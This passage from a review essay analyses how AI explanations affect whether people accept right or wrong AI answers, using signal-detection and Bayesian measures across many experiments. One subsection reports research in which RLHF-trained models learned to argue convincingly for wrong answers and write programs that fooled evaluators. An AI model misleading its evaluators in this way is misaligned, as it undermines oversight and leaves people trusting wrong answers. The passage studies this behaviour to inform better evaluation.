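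The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate. For a rate P from n judgments, the standard error of z(P) is roughly √[P(1 − P)/n] divided by the height of the standard bell curve at z(P). With P near 60% and n near 100, that is about 0.13. Each d′ is calculated from two such z values, so its standard error is about 0.18. A difference between two d′ values involves four, so its standard error is about 0.26. The 95% interval for the gain in d′ is therefore about −0.13 to 0.89 for the two-sided explanation and about −0.10 to 0.93 for the reasoning trace.

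So the experiment doesn't establish that either one improves discrimination. Nor does it establish that the four kinds of explanation improve it on average, because their average advantage over the answer alone is 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.20. The lower threshold with the one-sided rationale could also be due to chance, since the difference of 0.24 has a standard error of about 0.13. The paper's main text gives no significance tests or intervals for these comparisons. About 90 people per group would have been enough to detect a gain of 0.38 in d′ four times out of five.

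The calculation treats every judgment as independent, which isn't quite true. Each person made eight judgments, and some people accept answers more readily than others. Half of the judgments in each group also concern the same two right answers and the same two wrong ones, so a wrong answer with an unusually convincing rationale would affect the whole group's result. The acceptance rates in the paper's two results tables differ by up to 1.4 points, but using the other table's rates shifts d′ by at most 0.07 and doesn't change the ranking.

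The most reasonable reading is that every kind of explanation may have helped these participants somewhat, but these data aren't enough to rank the kinds. In every group with an explanation, acceptance rose more when the AI was right than when it was wrong, in both points and z units, so the experiment doesn't show that acceptance of wrong answers rose as much as acceptance of right ones.

Palod and colleagues also split the results by how well participants said they knew each problem. When people said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly with the answer alone, 63.6% with the trace and 61.5% with the two-sided explanation. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they did worst with the answer alone, judging 46.7% correctly, compared with 58.9% with the trace and 56.7% with the two-sided explanation. This makes some sense, because people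 who already know the answer have nothing to gain from arguments about it and could be talked out of a correct judgment. But each group made only about 200 judgments in all, so these results are even less certain than the main ones.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped them judge answers correctly. In 83.0% of cases, they said that the one-sided rationale helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. This was the highest share for any version, although a different model had written the rationale after the answer was produced. The reasoning trace scored lowest, at 56.5%. Participants accepted the AI's answer 86.7% of the time when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they called it unhelpful. They judged 55.8% of answers correctly in the first case and 66.7% in the second. Participants rated the trace after they had judged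 the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't show that convincing traces made people worse at spotting errors.

### Other measures of reliance

Palod and colleagues' main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% with the answer alone, 43.9% with the one-sided rationale, 43.6% with the summary, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation. The paper's introduction says that traces and rationales significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in these figures false trust is lower with every type of explanation.

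False trust is useful for judging how far to rely on decisions that have already passed a human check. It is less suited to comparing explanations across studies, because it depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right 95% of the time, people who accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as the one-sided group would have a false trust of only 4%. False trust also changes with the threshold. A person with a d′ of 0.5 who moves from a threshold of −0.5 to +0.5 lowers their false trust from 44% to 36% just by accepting fewer answers.

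Raees and Papangelis found that researchers still don't agree on how to measure appropriate reliance. One common approach uses two measures from Schemmer and colleagues, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces. Relative AI reliance is the share of initial mistakes that a person corrects after receiving correct advice from the AI. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially correct answers that the person keeps after receiving wrong advice.

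When a task has two options, relative AI reliance is the rate at which people accept the AI's answer when it is right, and relative self-reliance is one minus the rate at which they accept it when it is wrong. Both measures count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Readers can therefore calculate d′ and c from any study that reports both.

The same behaviour can look very different when a study leaves out cases where the person already agreed with the AI. Across ten datasets without explanations, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so people appear stubborn, whereas every group in the exam experiment had a negative c. Thresholds from the two kinds of study aren't comparable, because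 the exam participants mostly had no first answer to defend and their acceptance rates include answers they would have agreed with anyway.

Reporting the two measures separately can also leave it unclear whether an explanation helped. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than people shown feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than people shown no explanation. That looks like a lower threshold for accepting the AI's answer, and only a combined measure such as d′ can show whether discrimination changed too. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations raised relative AI reliance, but according to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), they had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. Discrimination improved if relative self-reliance really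 stayed the same.

Schoeffer and colleagues propose a single score for the quality of reliance, which runs from 0 at the lowest accuracy possible given the share of answers a person accepted to 1 at the highest. But the score doesn't fully separate judgment from readiness to accept. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a person who accepts half of its answers at random can expect a score of 0.5, while a person who accepts 70% at random can expect 0.3, even though neither is telling right answers from wrong ones. An explanation that only made people accept more answers could therefore lower the score, and comparisons between studies are risky for the same reason.

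*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* measures mistakes by the loss they cause. It compares the actual person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and always follows whichever answer is more likely to be right. The gap between them has two parts. Reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker would lose by having to follow the AI as often as the person did. Discrimination loss is the rest, and comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. Both are fractions of the most anyone could gain by combining the two answers instead of always using the better source. The method works with any number of options and can count some errors as worse than others.

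The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate when every case is a different text. The main analysis in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* lets this decision-maker learn from the outcomes of the same cases it has to decide, so part of the discrimination loss may be error that nobody could have avoided. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a more cautious estimate.

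Discrimination loss also depends on how often a person accepts the AI's answers. Someone who accepts every answer has no discrimination loss, because an ideal decision-maker who had to accept everything would do no better. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the AI's label and a statement of its overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw the label and a heatmap. The accuracy group also accepted the AI's labels more often than any other group, which may explain the smaller loss. The researchers suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people work out when to follow the AI, but the figure was the same for every review, so it couldn't have shown which labels were wrong.

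## What an explanation can reveal about whether an answer is right

### An explanation as evidence

A reader can treat an explanation as a piece of evidence about whether the answer is right. The odds on an answer are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. An AI that is right 80% of the time therefore starts with odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on these odds:

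odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing an explanation of this kind when the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing one when the answer is wrong. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the answer, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

If an AI explains every answer, its right and wrong answers all come with explanations. The presence of an explanation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that an answer is right. Only the content of an explanation can separate right answers from wrong ones. The random heatmaps in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment also had a ratio of 1, but people still accepted more of the AI's labels when they saw one.

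Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a reader finds its explanations convincing for 90% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones (the figures are invented). A convincing explanation multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 90/75 = 1.2, raising them from 4:1 to 4.8:1, or a probability of 83%. An unconvincing one multiplies the odds by 10/25 = 0.4, lowering them to 1.6:1, or 62%. The explanation therefore gives the reader some information, but the answer is more likely to be right than wrong in both cases, so a reader with no other knowledge should accept it either way.

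When a question has two options, someone who accepts only the convincing answers makes 77 correct decisions in 100, by accepting 72 right answers and rejecting five wrong ones. This is slightly worse than accepting every answer, which gives 80 correct decisions.

For an unconvincing explanation to change the decision, it has to bring the odds below 1, so with this AI its ratio must be below 0.25. The required ratio falls quickly as the AI gets more accurate. The last column of this table assumes that 10% of right answers still have unconvincing explanations:

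| AI's accuracy | Odds before | Ratio needed to justify rejection | Share of wrong answers that must have unconvincing explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.5 | below 0.67 | more than 15% |
| 80% | 4 | below 0.25 | more than 40% |
| 90% | 9 | below 0.11 | more than 90% |
| 95% | 19 | below 0.05 | impossible |

At 95% accuracy, 1,000 answers include 950 right ones, and 95 of those have unconvincing explanations. Even if all 50 wrong answers had unconvincing explanations too, most answers with such explanations would be right. With an AI this accurate, an unconvincing explanation justifies rejecting an answer only if fewer than about 5% of right answers have one.

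The same calculation works for people's verdicts in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues. People who saw the reasoning trace rejected 25% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones, so a rejection had a ratio of 0.54, the lowest of the five groups. The AI was right half the time, so the odds that an answer was right were 1 before anyone judged it, and any ratio below 1 made a rejected answer probably wrong. If these people rejected answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 80% of the time, 68% of the answers they rejected would be right. Their rejections would be worth following only if the AI's accuracy were below about 65%.

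Weak evidence can still be useful if the two kinds of mistake aren't equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the reader should accept an answer only if the odds that it's right are above 4 to 1. In the invented example, the reader would accept answers with convincing explanations and reject the others. Weak evidence can also help a reader decide what to check. In the same example, 13 of every 100 answers have unconvincing explanations, and five of those 13 are wrong. Checking 13 answers at random would find only two or three errors.

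A reader may also have evidence of their own. Suppose a quick look at the case leaves a doubt with a ratio of 0.4. The doubt lowers the odds from 4 to 1.6, and an unconvincing explanation lowers them further to 0.64, so the answer is probably wrong. But multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the doubt and the explanation are independent evidence. If the doubt came from reading the explanation, the reader has counted the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the related point that the combined value of the AI's signal and the person's own information is usually what matters for assistance, and that it can differ a lot from the value of the AI's signal alone.

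### Present, extractable and used

The 90% and 75% above describe what one reader finds convincing. Another reader might do better or worse with the same explanations, because readers can differ in how much information they are able to extract from an explanation and how much of that they use.

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which an AI misidentified a picture of a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler. Its explanation was the three photographs in its training data that were most similar to the picture, and all three showed Tennessee warblers. The explanation therefore contained evidence against the answer, but the photographs had no captions, so only someone who knew warblers could recognize it. That person would also have had to look closely and be willing to overrule the AI.

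When an experiment finds that explanations don't help, any of these steps may have failed. Captions would have helped a novice with the warblers, but they wouldn't help if the photographs were no more likely to match the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

### Faithfulness to the model

A faithful explanation accurately represents how the model reached its answer. An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong, so readers who want to know whether the answer is correct can't rely on faithfulness alone.

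In the wolf and husky test, for example, the highlighted snow was a faithful explanation, but it appeared with both right and wrong "wolf" answers, so its likelihood ratio was about 1.

An unfaithful explanation can also be good evidence. Suppose an AI dates a photograph to the 1960s from the grain of the film, then writes that the car in the background first went on sale in 1961. The car played no part in the model's answer, but if the claim about it is true, the photograph can't be from the 1950s.

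Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to how well people decide. They cite studies in which people's decisions did not differ significantly between those shown a model simple enough to inspect directly and those shown an explanation that only approximates a complicated model. They also doubt that readers make good use of feature highlights. If a highlight fits what readers already think, they may take it as confirmation, and if it doesn't, they may find it easier to explain the mismatch away.

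This argument is persuasive for most of the tasks researchers have tested. Faithfulness should matter more where a model's bad reasons usually lead to wrong answers and the reader can recognise a bad reason. One example may be a model that diagnoses lung cancer from something outside the lung. Even there, the model will sometimes be right for a bad reason, and the more often that happens, the less a bad reason suggests an error.

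Unfaithful explanations don't always persuade people either. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Some participants saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but had little to do with how the AI worked. People tended to stick to their own intuitions, and fewer of those who saw the bogus explanations followed the AI.

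### Wrong explanations of right answers

In the invented example, 10% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones had an unconvincing explanation, a ratio of 0.4. If 20% of right answers had one, the ratio would be 0.8, and an unconvincing explanation would be hardly any reason to doubt the answer.

Morrison and colleagues tested how people respond when explanations and answers are right or wrong independently of each other. They recruited 136 people, mostly with some knowledge of birds, and classed 83 as experts after a short test. Each participant identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with the AI's answer and an explanation. Half of the AI's answers were right. Explanations were correct for half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so an explanation's correctness was no evidence of whether the answer was right (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1).

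Some participants received three similar photographs as an explanation of the AI's answer. The researchers counted the photographs as correct if all three showed the species the AI had named, and as incorrect if at least two did not. When experts had identified a bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs were incorrect, but 29% of the time if they were correct. When the experts had been wrong and the AI was right, correct photographs raised the share who switched to its answer by 16 percentage points, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

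Three matching photographs made experts more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people took the photographs' consistency as a sign that the AI was certain. Some of the difference may have arisen because incorrect photographs sometimes helped people by showing the true species, as with the Tennessee warbler. Among non-experts, correct photographs raised the share who switched to right advice by 26 percentage points (p = 0.01) but made little difference when the advice was wrong.

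Other participants saw written descriptions of a bird's features, such as a yellow belly, a striped breast and a grey head. Whether the description was correct had no significant effect on how often experts resisted wrong advice. It also made little difference whether the wording was assertive ("definitely", "clearly") or cautious ("might be").

The researchers chose the cases by hand to get equal numbers of each combination, so their experiment shows how people react when the quality of an explanation is unrelated to the correctness of the answer. It doesn't show how closely the two are related in ordinary use. The underlying model was right on 1,609 (86%) of the 1,864 photographs they chose from. By the calculation above, incorrect photographs would justify rejecting this model's answer only if they were more than six times as common with wrong answers as with right ones.

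In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 participants sorted photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. One group worked alone, and the other three saw an AI's answer, which was always right. The language model GPT-4o wrote both correct and incorrect explanations for the answers. The incorrect ones described features visible in the building but attributed them to the wrong style.

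| Participants saw | Accuracy with the AI | Accuracy afterwards, without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

The AI was always right, so participants' accuracy with it equals the rate at which they accepted its answers. They accepted significantly fewer answers with incorrect explanations than with correct ones (p = 0.02), so the content of the explanations made some difference. But they still accepted 86% of the answers when the explanation didn't support them, about as many as with no explanation. Participants could open a description of each style at any time, which would have let them notice the mismatch.

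Incorrect explanations may also have affected what people learned. When participants were later asked to describe the three styles, those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, while those who had seen only answers scored 62.4% (p = 0.046). The difference in later accuracy between the groups with correct and incorrect explanations was less certain (p = 0.085).

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) also paired right answers to logic puzzles with misleading explanations and found that the explanations influenced people's decisions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that incorrect explanations still raised trust in some studies, while nonsensical or poor ones lowered it in others.

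### Training on approval

A convincing explanation is also weaker evidence when more wrong answers have one. If 90% of the wrong answers in the invented example had convincing explanations, the same share as for right answers, the ratio would be 1 and a convincing explanation would be no evidence that an answer is right.

Training on human approval could teach a model to argue as convincingly for wrong answers as for right ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters miss a mistake, a convincing argument for a wrong answer scores as well as an argument for a right one.

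In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on models with 7 billion parameters, which was small for the time. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model on either ratings of arguments for this task or general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

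New evaluators then judged the outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. On items that the model got wrong both before and after training, acceptance rose sharply:

| Training signal | Acceptance when wrong, before | Acceptance when wrong, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
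| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Across all items, evaluators accepted 6, 9 and 14 more outputs per 100 after the models were trained, in the same order, although the models were hardly more accurate. The evaluators also made about 16, 7 and 14 more mistakes per 100. Assuming the models' accuracy did not change, evaluators accepted roughly 11, 8 and 14 more wrong outputs per 100, while the number of right outputs they accepted fell by about five with the task-specific ratings and barely changed in the other two cases. Evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers from the model trained on the task-specific ratings, which is worse than random guessing.

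Before training, the model's mistakes often showed in its arguments. It might switch from defending one option to defending the other, or invent evidence unrelated to the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was correct. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when their answers were wrong, so the problem came from what the training rewarded. The measured rates are out of date because current models are far more capable, but the same incentive exists wherever developers reward approval and raters can't reliably spot mistakes.

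### The value of information

Likelihood ratios show which way an explanation should move a reader, but not how much better the reader's decisions could become. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure this with an ideal reader. This reader knows how often each combination of case, answer and explanation goes with each outcome, applies Bayes' rule and makes the best decision. Then

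value of information = ideal reader's average score with the information − average score without it.

In the invented example, an ideal reader who knows only the AI's accuracy and whether each explanation is convincing accepts every answer, so the explanation has a value of zero. If the AI were right 60% of the time, this reader would reject answers with unconvincing explanations and get 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 25% = 64% right, compared with 60% without explanations. The explanation would then have a value of four percentage points.

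Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an explanation has no value to the ideal reader if that reader can also see the case and the AI's answer. A program produced the explanation from the case and the answer, so the ideal reader could work it out without seeing it. The proof doesn't apply if the explanation draws on something the reader can't see, such as a document the AI looked up. Where it does apply, an explanation can help only because real readers miss information that is already in the case and the answer.

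Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore suggest measuring three quantities. The first is how much the ideal reader gains from seeing the case, which limits how much any explanation could help. The second is how much of that gain people miss when they decide without the explanation. Researchers estimate this by measuring how much worse the ideal reader does when given people's decisions instead of the case. The third is how much people's scores actually change when researchers randomly assign some of them to see the explanation.

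Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied their method to two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review task, people's own decisions captured only about a fifth of the available gain, which left a lot of room for help. In the beer and book reviews used by Bansal and colleagues, almost none of the explanations added information beyond people's own decisions. The one exception was the top-answer highlights on book reviews, which had also helped participants do better on the AI's mistakes. This could be a coincidence, since the AI made only eight mistakes in that task. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their method would have predicted the lack of benefit before Bansal and colleagues' experiment began.

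The third quantity here is just a change in accuracy, and accuracy can rise without better judgment. In the hotel-review task, accuracy rose by 10 points with genuine heatmaps and by 7 with random ones. The first two quantities are hard to estimate for text and images, and for these reviews the estimates depend on how the researchers grouped similar reviews.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were genuine or fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments still contained only about 30%, less than half of what they could have gotten from the predictions alone.

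Guo, Wu and colleagues also designed an explanation to point people to information they were missing. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices from six facts about each house, then revise their estimates after seeing the AI's. The researchers disguised two of the facts as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that the AI could use them but participants couldn't easily interpret them. A standard explanation showed how many dollars each fact added to or subtracted from the AI's estimate. The new version also highlighted the facts that gave the AI information missing from people's unaided guesses.

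The AI's estimate alone reduced people's average error by 6.0 percentage points. Adding the standard explanation made no real difference (5.9 points), while adding the highlights as well raised the reduction to 6.9. With a second AI that used only the four facts participants could understand, the version with highlights reduced the error by 5.3 points. The researchers built the missing information into the task, so the experiment shows that the idea can work under favourable conditions. Participants could also move their estimates part of the way towards the AI's, so the results don't show whether the highlights would help someone who has to accept or reject an answer.

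## Written explanations and reasoning traces from language models

Feature highlights made with LIME have some connection to the model's answer because they come from tests on the model. A language model can write a fluent argument for any answer, right or wrong, so its written rationale may have no such connection.

In an example from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, gave reasons to fit whichever degree of certainty the researchers requested. They asked it what two carts have in common just after colliding and sticking together, and it correctly chose velocity. When they told it to sound unsure, it wrote that velocity includes direction and that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When they told it to sound sure, it again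 wrote that velocity includes direction, but explained that the carts must have the same velocity.

People are bad at working out from a reasoning trace how a model reached its answer, even though a trace looks more like a record of that process than a written explanation does, since the model writes it before the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which steps in a trace influenced later steps and then asked people to identify them. People were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

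### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing them one after the other. In the first of three experiments, 27 master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, and participants chose the missing panel from eight options. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and they could revise their answer and confidence after each. In one half of the experiment, the explanation was a few lines of prose written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in the other half it was a heatmap from a specialised image model.

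| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but about as confident as before, while the explanation raised their confidence (p = 0.01) with little change in accuracy. These results combine prose and heatmap explanations, so they don't show that prose alone made people more confident.

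The explanations don't seem to have persuaded people to change their answers either. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, participants accepted its answer 64.8% of the time before seeing the explanation and 62.0% afterwards. When it was wrong, they had the correct answer 33.7% of the time at both stages. Participants had already committed to an answer twice before they saw the explanation, which may have made them less likely to change their minds. People who see an answer and its explanation together, as they usually do with a chatbot, could react differently.

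In the second experiment, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles. The AI was right on six of the ten, so copying its answers would have scored 60%. Students working alone got 24.6% right. Accuracy was 53.5% with the AI's answer, 57.0% with a written explanation added and 55.0% with a heatmap added. The fifth group saw the AI's answer and the probability it gave to each of the eight options, and got 60.5% right.

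The researchers also measured recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. Recovery was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities, a large difference but not a statistically significant one (p = 0.055). A more basic problem is that the two groups saw different mistakes. The written explanations came with Claude's answers and the probabilities came with the image model's, and the researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. Each group therefore saw four mistakes, and some of them may have been easier to spot than others.

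Cohen and colleagues have toned down their claims since the first version of the paper. That version described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on the AI without reliably making them more accurate. It also reported a significant difference in recovery between the groups (p < 0.001), but gave the same test statistic as for accuracy, probably by mistake. They have changed the title and now conclude that no single form of support was consistently best.

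The third experiment is the main reason for the change of emphasis. Eighty students answered ten questions from the law-school admission test, again with an AI that was right on six. The AI was ChatGPT-5, and there were 20 students in each group:

| Shown with the question | Acceptance when right | Recovery when wrong | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
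| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the AI's explanations, people accepted more of its right answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones, and their accuracy rose well above the AI's 60%. If explanations only persuaded, we would expect people to recover from fewer wrong answers. The expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment helped less.

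Because these questions had more than two options, a student could reject a wrong answer and still not choose the right one. The rise in recovery from 27.5% to 47.5% could mean that students accepted fewer wrong answers, or that they rejected about as many and were better at finding the right one. The estimate is also rough. Each group made 80 judgments of wrong answers, about the same four questions, and even if those judgments were independent, the 20-point difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points.

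Cohen and colleagues suggest that prose suits a verbal task better than a visual one, because readers of a puzzle explanation have to translate words back into shapes. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to give it the numbers before it could explain those puzzles. The probabilities in the puzzles were spread over several options, whereas ChatGPT-5 often gave its law-school answer a very high probability even when it was wrong, so its probabilities were a poor warning of errors.

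The instructions to the models also differed. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice. For the law-school questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a short note on every option, and students saw what it wrote. The law-school explanations therefore gave students something to compare with the AI's choice, including a comment on the right answer when the AI had chosen a wrong one. This difference seems at least as likely to explain the better recovery as the difference between words and shapes. (A logic question may also be easier to check against its own text.)

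A later experiment casts some doubt on the idea that explanations work best when their format matches the task. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, gave 204 people rationales either as text or as a diagram of linked statements. Diagrams helped people match their trust to the AI's correctness better than text did on verbal problems, but were worse than text on visual ones. In both cases, people preferred the less helpful format. The experiment compared only these two formats, so it doesn't show whether either was better than the answer alone.

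### A larger test on law-school questions

The encouraging result for law-school questions didn't recur in a much bigger experiment. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people answer ten questions of the same type with an AI that was right on five. One of the predictions they registered in advance was that seeing any reasoning would improve performance.

One group saw only GPT-5's answers. A second group, which also saw summaries of the model's reasoning, performed no better than the first, although they trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use. A third group, which saw full reasoning traces, did worse than the first. People in all three groups greatly overestimated how well they had done, and those who saw the full traces overestimated the most.

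The result for full traces is hard to interpret. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so the researchers used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They chose questions on which the two models performed equally well, but the text still came from a different model. People in this group also saw the answer only if they pressed a button after reading the trace. The lower scores could come from the length of the text, its quality or the extra step. Length is a plausible cause, since *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that people found raw traces from DeepSeek R1 more demanding and frustrating to read than summaries or explanations written afterwards.

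The comparison between summaries and answers alone is easier to interpret because both groups used GPT-5. With nearly 190 people per group, it is also much better evidence than a comparison between two groups of 20. But summaries may still have affected acceptance without changing accuracy much. If an AI is right half the time and people replace half of the wrong answers they reject with right ones, a 10-point rise in acceptance of both right and wrong answers would raise accuracy by only 2.5 points.

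The findings of the two experiments can both be right if the kind of text matters. A summary of a model's reasoning mostly supports the model's answer, whereas Cohen and colleagues gave students a note on each option. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of text on the same questions.

### Small effects on right and wrong advice

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives one of the more precise estimates of how a written explanation affects acceptance. The 240 participants had all bought or evaluated used cars, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. Each looked at 16 real listings from a German website and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts determined the right answers. GPT-5.1's advice was right on 12 of the 16 listings, and half of the participants also saw its short explanation.

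With explanations, people accepted right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%, and wrong advice 62.3% of the time, up from 60.0%. Their acceptance threshold (c) fell from −0.39 to −0.49, meaning they became somewhat readier to accept advice. Discrimination (d′), their ability to tell right advice from wrong, rose from 0.27 to 0.35. Treating every judgment as independent gives a 95% interval for the change in d′ of about −0.11 to 0.27, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight loss of discrimination to a modest gain.

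The increase for right advice was statistically significant (p = 0.007) and the increase for wrong advice wasn't (p = 0.52), but these results don't show that explanations affect only right advice. Participants saw three times as much right advice as wrong, which makes an effect on right advice easier to detect, and the direct comparison of the two effects found no significant difference.

Accuracy rose by about three points, because overriding the advice was usually a mistake. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, and every group scored well below the 75% it would have reached by always following the advice. The researchers do not take the rise in accuracy as evidence that explanations helped people recognise errors.

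If explanations work by persuasion, more persuasive ones should have a bigger effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports a preregistered test of this with 320 people. Using short profiles, half of them predicted whether students would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether people had high incomes. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. Within each half, one group saw only the predictions, and the other three also saw GPT-4o's explanations, written in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

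The results didn't support the researchers' predictions that people would follow the AI more often, and become less accurate, as the explanations became more persuasive. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the styles (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03), and there was weaker evidence of a rise with persuasive ones. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, and their exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off. People also took much longer to decide after reading them.

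In an unplanned, exploratory analysis, the researchers then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right. Compared with them, people who also saw explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase for wrong predictions was as large or larger. This fits the idea that explanations persuade people whether or not the prediction is right, but the researchers report no significance test for the split. Palod and colleagues describe a similar result from Kim and colleagues (2025), in which explanations raised reliance on both correct and incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions.

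### Length and tone

A longer explanation can also make an answer seem more reliable. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice academic questions, and others saw trivia questions. Most participants couldn't have answered the academic questions well without help, so they had to judge mainly from what the model wrote.

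The researchers used AUC to measure how well the estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' own internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. On the bell-curve model used for d′, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3 and an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.95. The models therefore had much better information about their own mistakes than their explanations conveyed.

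A second experiment varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. Long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers without reasons, and most confident in answers with long explanations. But the extra text didn't help them separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference.

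These models are now old, and participants gave estimates rather than accepting or rejecting each answer. In the multiple-choice part, they also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the AI's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. This suggests people had some sense of where the AI was weak but didn't do better themselves.

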